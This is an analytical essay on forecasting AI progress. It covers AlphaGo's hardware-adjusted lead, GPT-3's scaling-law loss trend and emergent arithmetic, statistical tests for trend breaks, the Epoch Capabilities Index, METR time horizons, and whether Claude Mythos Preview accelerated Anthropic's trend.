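*Input adjustment* means comparing results after allowing for differences in hardware, data, money and staff. Brundage's essay is an early attempt to do this for a famous AI result. He argues that people should track several records, such as the best performance by a small team on modest hardware and the best by a large team on far more hardware. Comparing AlphaGo with Crazy Stone mixes these two records, as would comparing Deep Blue with the programs on the Swedish rating list.

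DeepMind tested versions of AlphaGo on very different amounts of hardware, which makes part of the adjustment possible. The table combines Brundage's figures with Wedd's for the Fan Hui match.

| Program | Processors (CPUs) | GPUs | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | Slightly under 48 | 0 | High amateur |
| Facebook's darkfmcts3, largest version | 8 | 64 | 5 dan on KGS |
| AlphaGo, smallest version tested | 48 | 1 | About 2200 Elo |
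| AlphaGo, single machine | 48 | 8 | Low professional |
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | 1,202 | 176 | A little above Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo, largest version tested | 1,920 | 280 | Well over 3000 Elo |

(One of Wedd's pages says 176 GPUs for the Fan Hui match and the other says 48.)

Hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating by at least 800 Elo points, from amateur to professional strength. That is about three and a half stones at 230 points each, or three and a half years of progress at the old rate of one stone a year. On the smallest hardware, AlphaGo would have been only slightly stronger than the published versions of Crazy Stone and Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the newest Zen.

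Brundage also concludes from this range that if DeepMind had started the project ten or twenty years later with the same methods, cheaper hardware might have taken Go programs from amateur level to far beyond any human in one step. The apparent size of a jump can therefore depend on how long it takes for somebody to spend heavily on the problem.

The difference in staff was just as large. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including some with long experience of Go programming. Facebook had one or two on its program, and individuals, pairs and university groups had written most other Go programs. We should expect a larger team to make faster progress, so Brundage counts the scale of the effort as a reason to be slightly less impressed. It would have been more surprising if DeepMind had got the same result by applying its existing Atari program to Go.

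Rival programs were also improving. In the months before the announcement, Facebook's program rose by two or three dan to a solid 5 dan. In January 2016, an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS, reportedly after its developers added neural networks. DeepMind's comparison chart did not include these versions, so it exaggerated AlphaGo's lead over them.

Brundage concludes that AlphaGo was an impressive achievement and, judging by its reported performance, perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. But he says it is not obvious that AlphaGo departed at all from a trend that accounts for effort, data and hardware.

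### What remains after the adjustment

Other researchers thought the methods themselves were a large advance. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* quotes Jonathan Schaeffer, who wrote the champion checkers program, calling AlphaGo "a huge leap forward". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, thought the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined existing components. An expert in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go* (2016) considered AlphaGo a more significant advance in machine learning than Deep Blue.

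Evidence from the programs supports them. According to Brundage's own essay, AlphaGo outperformed every existing program even without tree search. Its single-machine version appears to have been stronger than the largest version of Facebook's program, with an eighth as many GPUs but six times as many CPUs.

Earlier programmers had also tried large computers, with much less success. MoGo ran on an 800-node supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap against an 8-dan professional. At a 2011 event in Taipei, a later version of MoGo had up to 720 processor cores and Zen had 26, but Zen won the Computer Olympiad every year from 2011 to 2015. The computers of 2008 were slower and lacked GPUs, so the comparison with AlphaGo is not exact, but it suggests that a rival could not have matched AlphaGo just by borrowing Google's machines. Forecasters can take input adjustment too far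 by assuming that any program would have gained as much from the same hardware, since the ability to use more hardware well depends partly on the method.

The best evidence comes from the progress smaller teams made after DeepMind published its methods. In July 2016, Chou Chun-Hsun, a 9-dan professional, beat the program Zen when it had a two-stone handicap and lost when it had three. A year later Zen beat Chou twice without a handicap, and so did CGI, another program that had needed large handicaps in 2015. Zen had gained about two stones or more in a year, at least twice the old rate.

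Some of that gain came from better hardware, and Zen had a corporate sponsor by then. But its hardware was still modest. In late 2016, it was running on a single computer that cost about $15,000 when it won one game of an even match against Cho Chikun and lost the other two. If AlphaGo had depended entirely on an enormous computer and a large staff, the rest of the field should not have caught up with professionals so soon.

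Brundage had wondered how much AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. Those games were evidently not essential, since AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself and became much stronger than the version that beat Lee.

But OpenAI estimated that training AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much computation as training AlexNet, according to *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). If processors double in power every two years, the same hardware budget buys only eight times as much computing power after six years. The remaining factor of nearly 40,000 had to come from bigger budgets, longer training and more specialized chips.

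AlphaGo Zero and Master, another 2017 version of AlphaGo, are both far above the usual trend in training computation. People sometimes cite this as proof of a jump, but it only shows a jump in inputs. It doesn't show that the programs played better than their inputs would predict, and if anything it makes their strength less surprising.

### How much was a break

AlphaGo's lead of about three stones in March 2016 can be divided only roughly between method and scale. On the smallest hardware, the October version had almost no lead over the best rivals, while the single-machine version was already at a low professional level. Perhaps one of the three stones came from a better method and would have remained on similar hardware. The other two came mostly from the scale of DeepMind's effort, though only a method as good as AlphaGo's could have turned so much hardware into strength.

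Much of AlphaGo's progress seemed sudden because the work was unpublished. The public learned of the October match almost four months late, and AlphaGo played Lee six weeks after that. By the estimates above, it gained between about 1.3 and 3.3 stones in the five months between the matches. People inside DeepMind could follow this improvement by playing each new version against the October one. Outsiders had only the two matches to judge by, and saw a program go from unknown to champion in less than two months.

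Someone forecasting when a program would beat the Go champion should have predicted an earlier date whether AlphaGo's progress came from a better method or a bigger budget. But the cause matters when forecasters apply the result to other milestones. Before 2014 hardly anyone had spent serious money on Go, so the first company to do so could gain several years at once. It could also do so quickly, because it didn't need chips made only for Go. Deep Blue's chips were useful only for chess, but the chips that ran AlphaGo in 2017 also did other work for Google, such as processing Street View images, according to The Conversation's *Google's latest Go victory shows machines are no longer just learning*.

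AlphaGo was therefore good evidence that other neglected problems might be solved earlier than expected if a large laboratory worked on them and a promising method already existed. It was weaker evidence about problems on which large companies were already spending heavily, because progress on those problems could not get the same boost from a first serious attempt.

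## GPT-3 and a trend few people were watching

Outsiders could not follow AlphaGo's progress because DeepMind kept it private. OpenAI, however, published the trend behind GPT-3 four months before the model, which matched it almost exactly. People were still surprised that a program trained only to predict text could also add numbers and unscramble words, because the trend described only how well a program predicts text.

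### What was new in May 2020

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had almost the same design but 1.5 billion parameters.

Earlier language models usually needed further training on thousands of labeled examples to do a new task well. GPT-3 could often do so with a few dozen examples in its *prompt*, the text a user gives it to continue. To test addition, for instance, the researchers showed it fifty solved sums followed by an unsolved one. GPT-3 inferred the task from the prompt alone, without any change to its parameters. This ability, known as *few-shot learning*, was mostly absent in GPT-2, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021).

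GPT-3 was slightly ahead of the trend in model size. The largest models of its kind had grown from about 0.1 billion parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020, or tenfold every nine months. GPT-3 was ten times larger again and came three and a half months later, about half a year early.

GPT-3 was not early in terms of computing power. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts its training at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second. That is only about twice what DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero in 2017, though no earlier language model had been trained with that much.

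### The trend in prediction loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

Researchers average this over a large sample of text the model has not seen. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 11%, because e^(−2.2) is 0.11.

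In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, reported that loss follows a *power law*. On such a curve, multiplying the computing power by a fixed factor always divides the loss by a fixed factor:

loss = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the computing power used in training, C₀ is a constant and α is about 0.050. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of C, as long as the model and its data grew too.

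The GPT-3 paper's fit of loss against computing power has an exponent of about 0.048, so ten times the computing power reduces the loss by about 10% (10^(−0.048) ≈ 0.895). *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) later estimated a similar exponent, roughly 1/20.

OpenAI trained eight models of different sizes for the paper, all on the same amount of text. One was about as large as GPT-2 and had a loss of about 2.2. GPT-3 took roughly 135 times as much computing power, so the power law predicts a loss of 2.2 × 135^(−0.048), or about 1.74. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 departed from the curve only slightly, if at all. The extra computing power had raised the typical probability of the right token from 11% to about 18%.

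Before GPT-3, a careful forecaster could still have doubted that the curve would hold. Kaplan and colleagues had tested nothing larger than 1.5 billion parameters. They had also worked out that their equations contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to break down by then. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is inside that range. No one had a good theory of why loss should follow a power law, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still describes the reason as unclear. Someone who had put the chance of a bend at 30% learned a good deal from GPT-3 about whether the trend held over the hundredfold increase that had just happened, but less about whether it would hold over the next one.

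### Abilities that did not follow a line

The table gives scores from the GPT-3 paper for models tested with examples in the prompt. The last column gives the score a forecaster in early 2020 would have predicted for GPT-3 after testing the two smaller models and assuming that every doubling in size adds the same number of points.

| Test | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | GPT-3, 175 billion | Straight-line forecast for GPT-3 |
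|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 7% | 32% | 58% | 71% | 85% |
| Eight language tests (SuperGLUE) | 50% | 60% | 67% | 73% | 81% |
| Removing stray symbols from a word | 0.1% | 4% | 27% | 67% | 13% |
| Two-digit addition | 2% | 4.5% | 55.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2% | 0.6% | 8% | 80% | 1% |

The trend line predicts too much improvement on trivia and general language, where the gains got smaller, and is useless for predicting arithmetic. A forecaster who had tested GPT-2-sized models on addition would have concluded that language models were bad at it and would stay bad.

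Some of the steepness comes from the spacing of the models. Most were about twice as large as the one before, but GPT-3 was more than thirteen times as large as the next one down, a gap of nearly four doublings. On the stray-symbols test, the score rose 16 points in the single doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters and then only about 11 points per doubling up to GPT-3, so progress per doubling was slowing where the chart seems to rise most sharply. The jump in two-digit addition is harder to explain this way, because the score rose from 12% to 55.5% in the single doubling from 6.7 to 13 billion.

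Leaked answers probably don't explain GPT-3's arithmetic results. The researchers searched the training text for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3 also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a one, which suggests that it was calculating more than recalling answers.

Other abilities hardly improved. GPT-3 could restore a word spelled backwards less than 1% of the time, and it did no better than guessing on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The same fall in loss accompanied perfect two-digit addition and almost complete failure at reversing words, so a forecaster could not have predicted either result from the loss alone.

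### Unobserved or unforecastable

One reading of GPT-3 is that it followed an existing trend that few people were watching. Researchers had reported predictable gains from scale as early as 2017, and "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" was publicly available in January 2020. OpenAI's researchers extended the curve and reasoned that few-shot learning might improve with scale as loss did, which turned out to be correct.

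Some people who did watch a trend misread it. LAMBADA tests how well a model predicts the last word of a passage. In spring 2020 a group of researchers pointed out that doubling the size of the best model had added only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". At 1.5 points per doubling, GPT-3 should have scored about 73%. It scored 76% without examples in its prompt, only a little higher.

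GPT-3 scored 86% on LAMBADA when the prompt included examples. A version with 2.7 billion parameters scored 78% the same way, while the previous record, from a 17-billion-parameter model, was 68%. Much of the apparent leap therefore came from better prompting, which also worked on a model far smaller than the record holder. The trend was unobserved simply because nobody had published the measurement.

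The other reading is that nobody could have forecast the abilities that surprised people, because nobody knew how loss translates into them. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that smooth improvement in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". They compared it to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without showing which inventions are behind it.

There is a mathematical reason why a small fall in loss could matter a lot. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly writes the law with a floor, L∞:

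loss = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

If the floor were 1.5, a fall from 2.2 to 1.74 would remove about two-thirds of the loss that any model could remove, which sounds more impressive than a fall of 21%. But the floor is hard to estimate, and a forecaster who knew it still couldn't tell from it whether the model would improve at addition or at spelling.

The first reading fits average performance across many tasks, while the second fits particular skills. In early 2020, a forecaster could have predicted that a model a hundred times larger would be better at most language tasks, and roughly how much better on some. But nothing published by then would have let them predict that it would add two-digit numbers perfectly.

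### What people predicted, and how it went

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, had expected a large increase in model size in early 2020. They had also overestimated how much the best score on a standard test of text prediction would improve in 2019, mostly because of the question's wording. Neither forecast could show whether they expected few-shot learning. They could have predicted GPT-3's parameter count correctly and still been astonished by what it did.

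Gwern had expected a model of about 100 billion parameters, but suspected that the curves were starting to bend and that further scaling would by then be hard to justify. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind. *The Scaling Hypothesis* argues that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when they are large enough and trained on enough varied data. It recommends models with trillions of parameters and asks, "How do we predict what emerges when?" Gwern had no answer, and observed that standard benchmark scores gave little hint of the creative writing GPT-3 could produce.

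Gwern was right that scaling would keep improving models, but the essay considered it unlikely that many organizations would change their research plans, much less start an arms race. By 2022, several had built their own versions of GPT-3. Parameter count also turned out to be a poor trend to extrapolate. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and Gwern then predicted that growth in parameters would halt.

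*Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern's 2022 follow-up, recalls that the initial consensus on the GPT-3 paper was disappointment, because a model a hundred times larger had brought only moderate gains in scores. Half a year later, researchers were saying they had predicted it all along. Recollections like these are poor evidence of what was foreseeable, and forecasters should give much more weight to predictions written down beforehand.

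Lukas Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) was the most careful attempt to predict test scores from the loss curve. Finnveden plotted all eight models' scores against their loss instead of their size, rescaled the scores so that random guessing counted as zero, and grouped the tests into eleven categories.

In OpenAI's chart, average scores had seemed to accelerate at the end. Finnveden found that this was largely because ten of the tests were arithmetic, which gave one narrow skill a large share of the average. With each category weighted equally, most of the acceleration disappeared, and GPT-3 was in line with the trend from the smaller models. Finnveden suspected that scores on arithmetic and unscrambling rose so sharply because these are narrow tasks that become easy once a model has learned the method. If the tasks that matter most for the economy are equally narrow,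 further scaling could bring more surprises, but Finnveden thought most of the value would come from doing a wide range of things well and so expected fewer surprises.

Finnveden then extended the trend lines, and near-perfect scores on these tests seemed to require at least a thousand times more computing power, at a cost of about $1 billion. The increase was more likely to be 100,000 to a million times if developers changed nothing else. Finnveden also expected better methods to reduce the requirement perhaps tenfold, and would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough.

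OpenAI's GPT-4 provided a partial check on Finnveden's forecast in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 70 times as much computing power as GPT-3's. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending to a description, GPT-3 had scored 79% and GPT-4 scored 95.3%, close to the human score of 95.6%. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, the score rose from 78% to 87.5%, still short of the human 94%. On these two tests, at least, progress was somewhat faster than Finnveden's central guess. But OpenAI had also improved its data and methods, so we can't tell from GPT-4 what computing power alone would have achieved.

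### Are sudden abilities produced by the metric?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' scores. GPT-3's arithmetic was one of their examples. Google's *PaLM* reported more that year. The model's scores on many tasks rose steeply at its largest size, 540 billion parameters.

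In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from researchers' choice of metric. Arithmetic tests usually give no credit unless every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right independently with probability p gets a five-digit answer right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all five right |
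|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The left-hand column rises steadily, and the right-hand column seems to take off. Schaeffer and colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from GPT-3 models by how many digits were wrong, and most of the sudden jump disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two metrics, neither of which gives partial credit.

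This resembles the chess champion example, in which a program whose Elo rating rises steadily goes from hopeless to winning within a few years. On this account, many emergent abilities appear when steady progress crosses a threshold, and a forecaster who tracks accuracy on individual digits can anticipate them.

The formula does not fully account for GPT-3's figures, though. The 13-billion-parameter model got 55.5% of two-digit sums right, which implies an accuracy of about 74% on each column of digits. At that rate it should have got 41% of three-digit sums right, but it got 8%. The calculation is crude, partly because these models read numbers in irregular chunks rather than digit by digit. Still, a forecaster who applied the formula to the two-digit score would have overestimated the three-digit score by a factor of about five.

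The dispute was partly about what counts as a prediction. Wei and colleagues agreed with their critics that something was changing smoothly beneath the test scores. They had already noticed that models could assign higher probability to correct answers while their scores stayed flat. But the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters in practice, since an accountant, for example, needs the whole sum to be right. A smoother metric helps only if someone has chosen it and measured it on small models before the large one arrives, and knows what value makes the ability useful.

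### Predicting scores in advance

OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a set of programming problems, from models that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI chose the problems, and it had many smaller models of the same design, which outsiders lack. It also acknowledged that some other abilities remained hard to predict.

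Work from 2025 is divided on how far this method extends. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho re-examined published results and found that test scores followed a predictable trend on only 39% of tasks. Small changes in the setup, such as measuring loss on different text, could change the trend. Later that year, in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Jakub Krajewski and colleagues were more optimistic. They fitted accuracy directly to computing power, without using loss, and a simple curve worked well on several popular tests when they kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed.

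These results are compatible. A developer who holds the training recipe constant and picks well-behaved tests can forecast scores fairly well, but forecasters outside the company seldom know the recipe, and they care about abilities that may not have a test yet. Theory offers little help so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats even the loss curve as a local description that can change from one range to another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that people design how a model learns but do not specify what it learns.

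So a forecaster who had accepted the loss curve before May 2020 had little reason to move a date that depended on average performance across many language tasks, but had good reason to widen the range in both directions for a date that depended on one skill. A skill on which small models score 1% may improve greatly with the next increase in scale, as three-digit addition did, or may hardly improve, as spelling a word backwards did.

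## Has the trend itself changed? Tests, and the case of Claude Mythos Preview

The pace of AI progress roughly doubled in 2024, according to the broadest measures available. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, suggested that the pace might be doubling again. The model was about five months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, but a one-time gain could also have explained that lead, and public scores up to August showed no faster trend. But in November, evaluators with access to Anthropic's internal data estimated that the company's rate of progress had about doubled.

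### Fitting one line, then two

The usual test for a slope change is the *Chow test*, named after the economist Gregory Chow. A forecaster fits one straight line to all the scores, squares the gap between each score and the line, and adds up the squares. The forecaster then splits the scores at some date, fits a separate line to each part and adds up the squares again. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test asks whether they fit better by more than chance would explain:

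F = ((E₁ − E₂) / 2) / (E₂ / (n − 4))

Here E₁ is the total squared error with one line, E₂ is the total with two, and n is the number of scores. If the trend never changed, F should usually be around 1.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) applied this test to AI models' skill at designing machine-learning experiments. Each model proposed experiments on eight research problems, and the same separate AI wrote and ran the code for all of them. The main metric is the *compute multiplier*, which is 2 for a model that needs half as much computing time as a human expert to reach the same result.

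Jaffe and Sherburn fitted the logarithm of the multiplier for 17 leading models, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in 2026. One line explains 82% of the variation, and two lines that meet the data on either side of December 11, 2025 explain 96%. The unexplained share falls from 0.18 to 0.04, so F is (0.14 / 2) / (0.04 / 13), or about 23. (The unrounded figures give 26.5.)

Jaffe and Sherburn chose December 11, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, after testing about a dozen dates. They tried every release date that left at least three models on each side and kept the one with the highest F. Trying that many dates will produce a fairly high F somewhere, even if the trend is perfectly straight.

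To correct for this, they simulated 3,000 histories with no break, by adding randomly drawn errors to the single line, and ran the whole search on each one. Fewer than one in a thousand produced an F as high as the real one. They also repeated the test with models' ECI scores in place of their release dates, to see whether skill at experiments had sped up relative to general ability. The trend broke at GPT-5.2 again, and chance would produce so strong a break only 0.3% of the time.

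The correction matters a great deal for their other metric, the *performance multiplier*, which compares final results regardless of computing time. Its highest F was 7.2, also at GPT-5.2. If Jaffe and Sherburn had picked that date beforehand, a straight trend would have had less than a 1% chance of producing an F that high. Because they had searched for the date with the highest F, the chance was 12%, so they kept a single line.

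The same models on the same problems broke the trend on one metric but not on the other. The compute multiplier went from doubling every 14 months to every 3 months (95% range: 1.7 to 5 months), while the performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months throughout. One possible reason is that results improve slowly late in a run, so a model that finishes slightly ahead of the expert may have matched the expert's best result much earlier. Opus 5.5's final results were only 1.14 times as good as the expert's, but its compute multiplier was 2.3.

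A forecaster who cares about the cost of research would use the first metric and expect rapid change, while one who cares about its quality would use the second and see no acceleration.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

TasteVal measures one skill. Measuring general ability over several years is harder, because models soon get nearly perfect scores on any given test. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which assumes that

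expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. This is the Elo formula in a slightly different form, with a test in place of the opponent. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%.

A computer then searches for the abilities and difficulties that best match all the known scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Two models can be compared even if they were never given the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests, much as two chess players can be compared through shared opponents.

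For example, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, the pronoun test, at 0 and its value of a at 1. They estimated GPT-4's ability at 1.60, so the formula predicts a score of 83%, compared with the 87.5% OpenAI had reported. Epoch AI rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

One number can't capture everything a model does. Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a major coding test and worse on one that involves images. A company's ECI therefore depends partly on which tests go into it, which matters for Mythos Preview.

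Ho and colleagues also simulated how quickly the index would reveal an acceleration. They generated test scores from invented histories in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled, then searched the scores for a break. With moderate noise, the search detected the doubling two to three months after it began.

But the search also reported an acceleration in 38% of the histories that had none. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. The search counted any break where the slope rose by more than a set ratio, without a correction like the one in TasteVal.

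Suppose a forecaster starts with a 3% probability that the slope has doubled, as in the worked example of Bayes' rule, and the search never misses a real doubling. An alarm then raises the probability to only 7.5% if the false alarm rate is 38%, and to 18% if the rate is 14%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

### The acceleration of 2024

When Ho and colleagues ran the search on real scores, they found a break in April 2024, after which progress was 1.95 times as fast. The search produces false positives often enough that this result would not be convincing alone, but a separate measure sped up at about the same time.

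That measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete half the time. In its original study, METR used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It also found signs that the doubling time had fallen to about four months in 2024.

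Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to only the early part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months, then added one more score and repeated the process. A curve that fits noise in the past scores tends to do badly on this test.

On three of four metrics (ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests), a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for acceleration. Two separate lines predicted best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The first reasoning model was OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024. The line for reasoning models starts with a jump in level and is two to three times as steep as the other.

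The fourth metric, a set of unusual programming problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three metrics that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by rewarding correct ones. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

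With data up to August 2026, Epoch AI estimates the trend at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the earlier kind. The table compares some record-setting reasoning models with the trend line for the earlier kind, extended at its unrounded slope of 6.4 points a year.

| Model | Released | ECI | Older line | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 |
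| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.4 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 143.7 | 35 |

The first of these records was not very surprising. In September 2024, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next model, based on the older trend line, was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini fell inside it. Three months later, o1 was well outside it. A forecaster could still have explained both results as a level jump, but that would have kept the lead at about 16 months, and the lead has since more than doubled.

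It is less clear that reasoning models caused all of the acceleration. The break that Ho and colleagues found came five months before o1-preview. Epoch AI's list also suggests an earlier start, because the record among models without reasoning rose by only 0.3 points between March 2023 and February 2024, then by 11 points over the next year. The average of 6 points a year combines a nearly flat year with a fast one. The flat year may be partly an error, since GPT-4's score is uncertain by about five points. Even so, a forecaster should not assume that progress would return to 6 points a year if reasoning stopped improving.

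### A rival forecast of plateaus

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue that METR's time horizons fit a different pattern, in which AI advances through a series of technologies that each improve quickly and then level off. On this view, the overall trend looks exponential only as long as a new technology arrives in time to replace the last.

They first fitted a single S-shaped curve to METR's data up to November 2025. Such a curve is steepest at its midpoint, halfway to its ceiling, and the fit placed that midpoint in June 2025. METR's figure for the best models had been about an hour that March, so the curve implied a ceiling of only a few hours.

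Their preferred model has two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

In this forecasting model, the base ability of language models and the added benefit of reasoning each follow an S-shaped curve, weighted by γ₁ and γ₂ respectively. The midpoint of the base-ability curve was in November 2024, and the midpoint of the reasoning curve was due on June 6, 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off, unless there is another breakthrough.

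The forecast has done badly so far. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. These figures aren't exactly comparable with older ones because the tasks changed, but 27 hours is far above a ceiling of a few hours. The two-part model is harder to reject because its predictions had differed from the exponential's for less than five months, though a doubling time of 3.6 months does not look like a plateau.

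The S-shaped curve had an average squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the way errors were measured favored the S-shaped curve. Ge and colleagues fitted that curve to the time horizon itself and measured both curves' errors in the horizon too. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a doubling from one minute to two the same weight as a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues also judged both curves on data already used to fit them, a limitation they acknowledge. Epoch AI's method of predicting later scores is a better guide to which curve to extend.

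Their broader point still holds, even though the forecast failed. A straight line on the chart may depend on new breakthroughs, as Deep Blue's steady rise depended on IBM paying for ever faster chips, and the line does not show whether more breakthroughs are coming.

### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's own trend

Anthropic calculates its own version of ECI, using different tests. Its models' scores had risen along a fairly straight line until Mythos Preview. Anthropic got two very different estimates of how much the slope had changed, depending on where it put the break.

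Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) made a similar calculation in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, using scores they read off Anthropic's chart. They put Opus 4.5 at 145, Opus 4.6 at 152 and Mythos Preview at 161, and based their earlier rate on two Claude models released in 2024 and early 2025.

| Calculation | Later period starts at | Earlier points per year | Later points per year | Ratio |
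|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Anterola and colleagues | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 16.4 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Anterola and colleagues | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16.4 | 53.9 | 3.29 |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All four ratios describe the same model. The two highest cover only the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so they depend heavily on the release dates. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, Anterola and colleagues' ratio of 3.29 would have been about 1.65. Jaffe and Sherburn's rule requires three models on each side of a break, which would have excluded a break at Opus 4.6 because only two models were available for the later line.

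The distance from the old line is a more stable measure. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 fits a line to eight earlier models, up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7, a smaller model that Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead, which is within the usual scatter.

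Five months fits a doubled slope very well. If Anthropic's rate had doubled when it released Opus 4.5, its best model should have been 5.0 points above the old line by April 7. But a level jump of five or six points would have produced the same score, so Mythos Preview's score doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations.

Opus 4.7's score was better evidence for telling them apart. If Anthropic had found a way to improve models of every size, Opus 4.7 should probably have been well above the trend line too. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi took its ordinary score as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. A company can increase model size again, but not every two months, so this explanation suggests a level jump. The evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before it could apply whatever it had learned from Mythos Preview.

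### Against every company's trend

Ramez Naam objected that Anthropic had mostly been catching up with OpenAI, though Ryan Greenblatt doubted this. Epoch AI's list has no score for Mythos Preview, so Naam had to convert Anthropic's for his analysis, but Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Part of his argument can be checked without a conversion. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the public index, when Epoch AI's line for all companies was at 157.1. About the first two points of Anthropic's next gain would therefore only have brought it level with that line.

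Mythos Preview's position is harder to determine. Four earlier Claude models have both a public score and one that Anterola and colleagues read from Anthropic's chart, and the public scores are three to five points higher. Adding that difference to Mythos Preview's 161 gives 164 to 166. The line for all companies was at 159.5 in early April, so the model would have been about four to five and a half months ahead of it. On this estimate, Naam's objection makes little difference.

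A second estimate supports him. In June Anthropic released Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and the closely related Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public index. If Mythos Preview was no stronger than Fable 5, it was at most three points above the line in April, or two and a half months ahead, and less than a point above OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out sixteen days later and scored 161.7.

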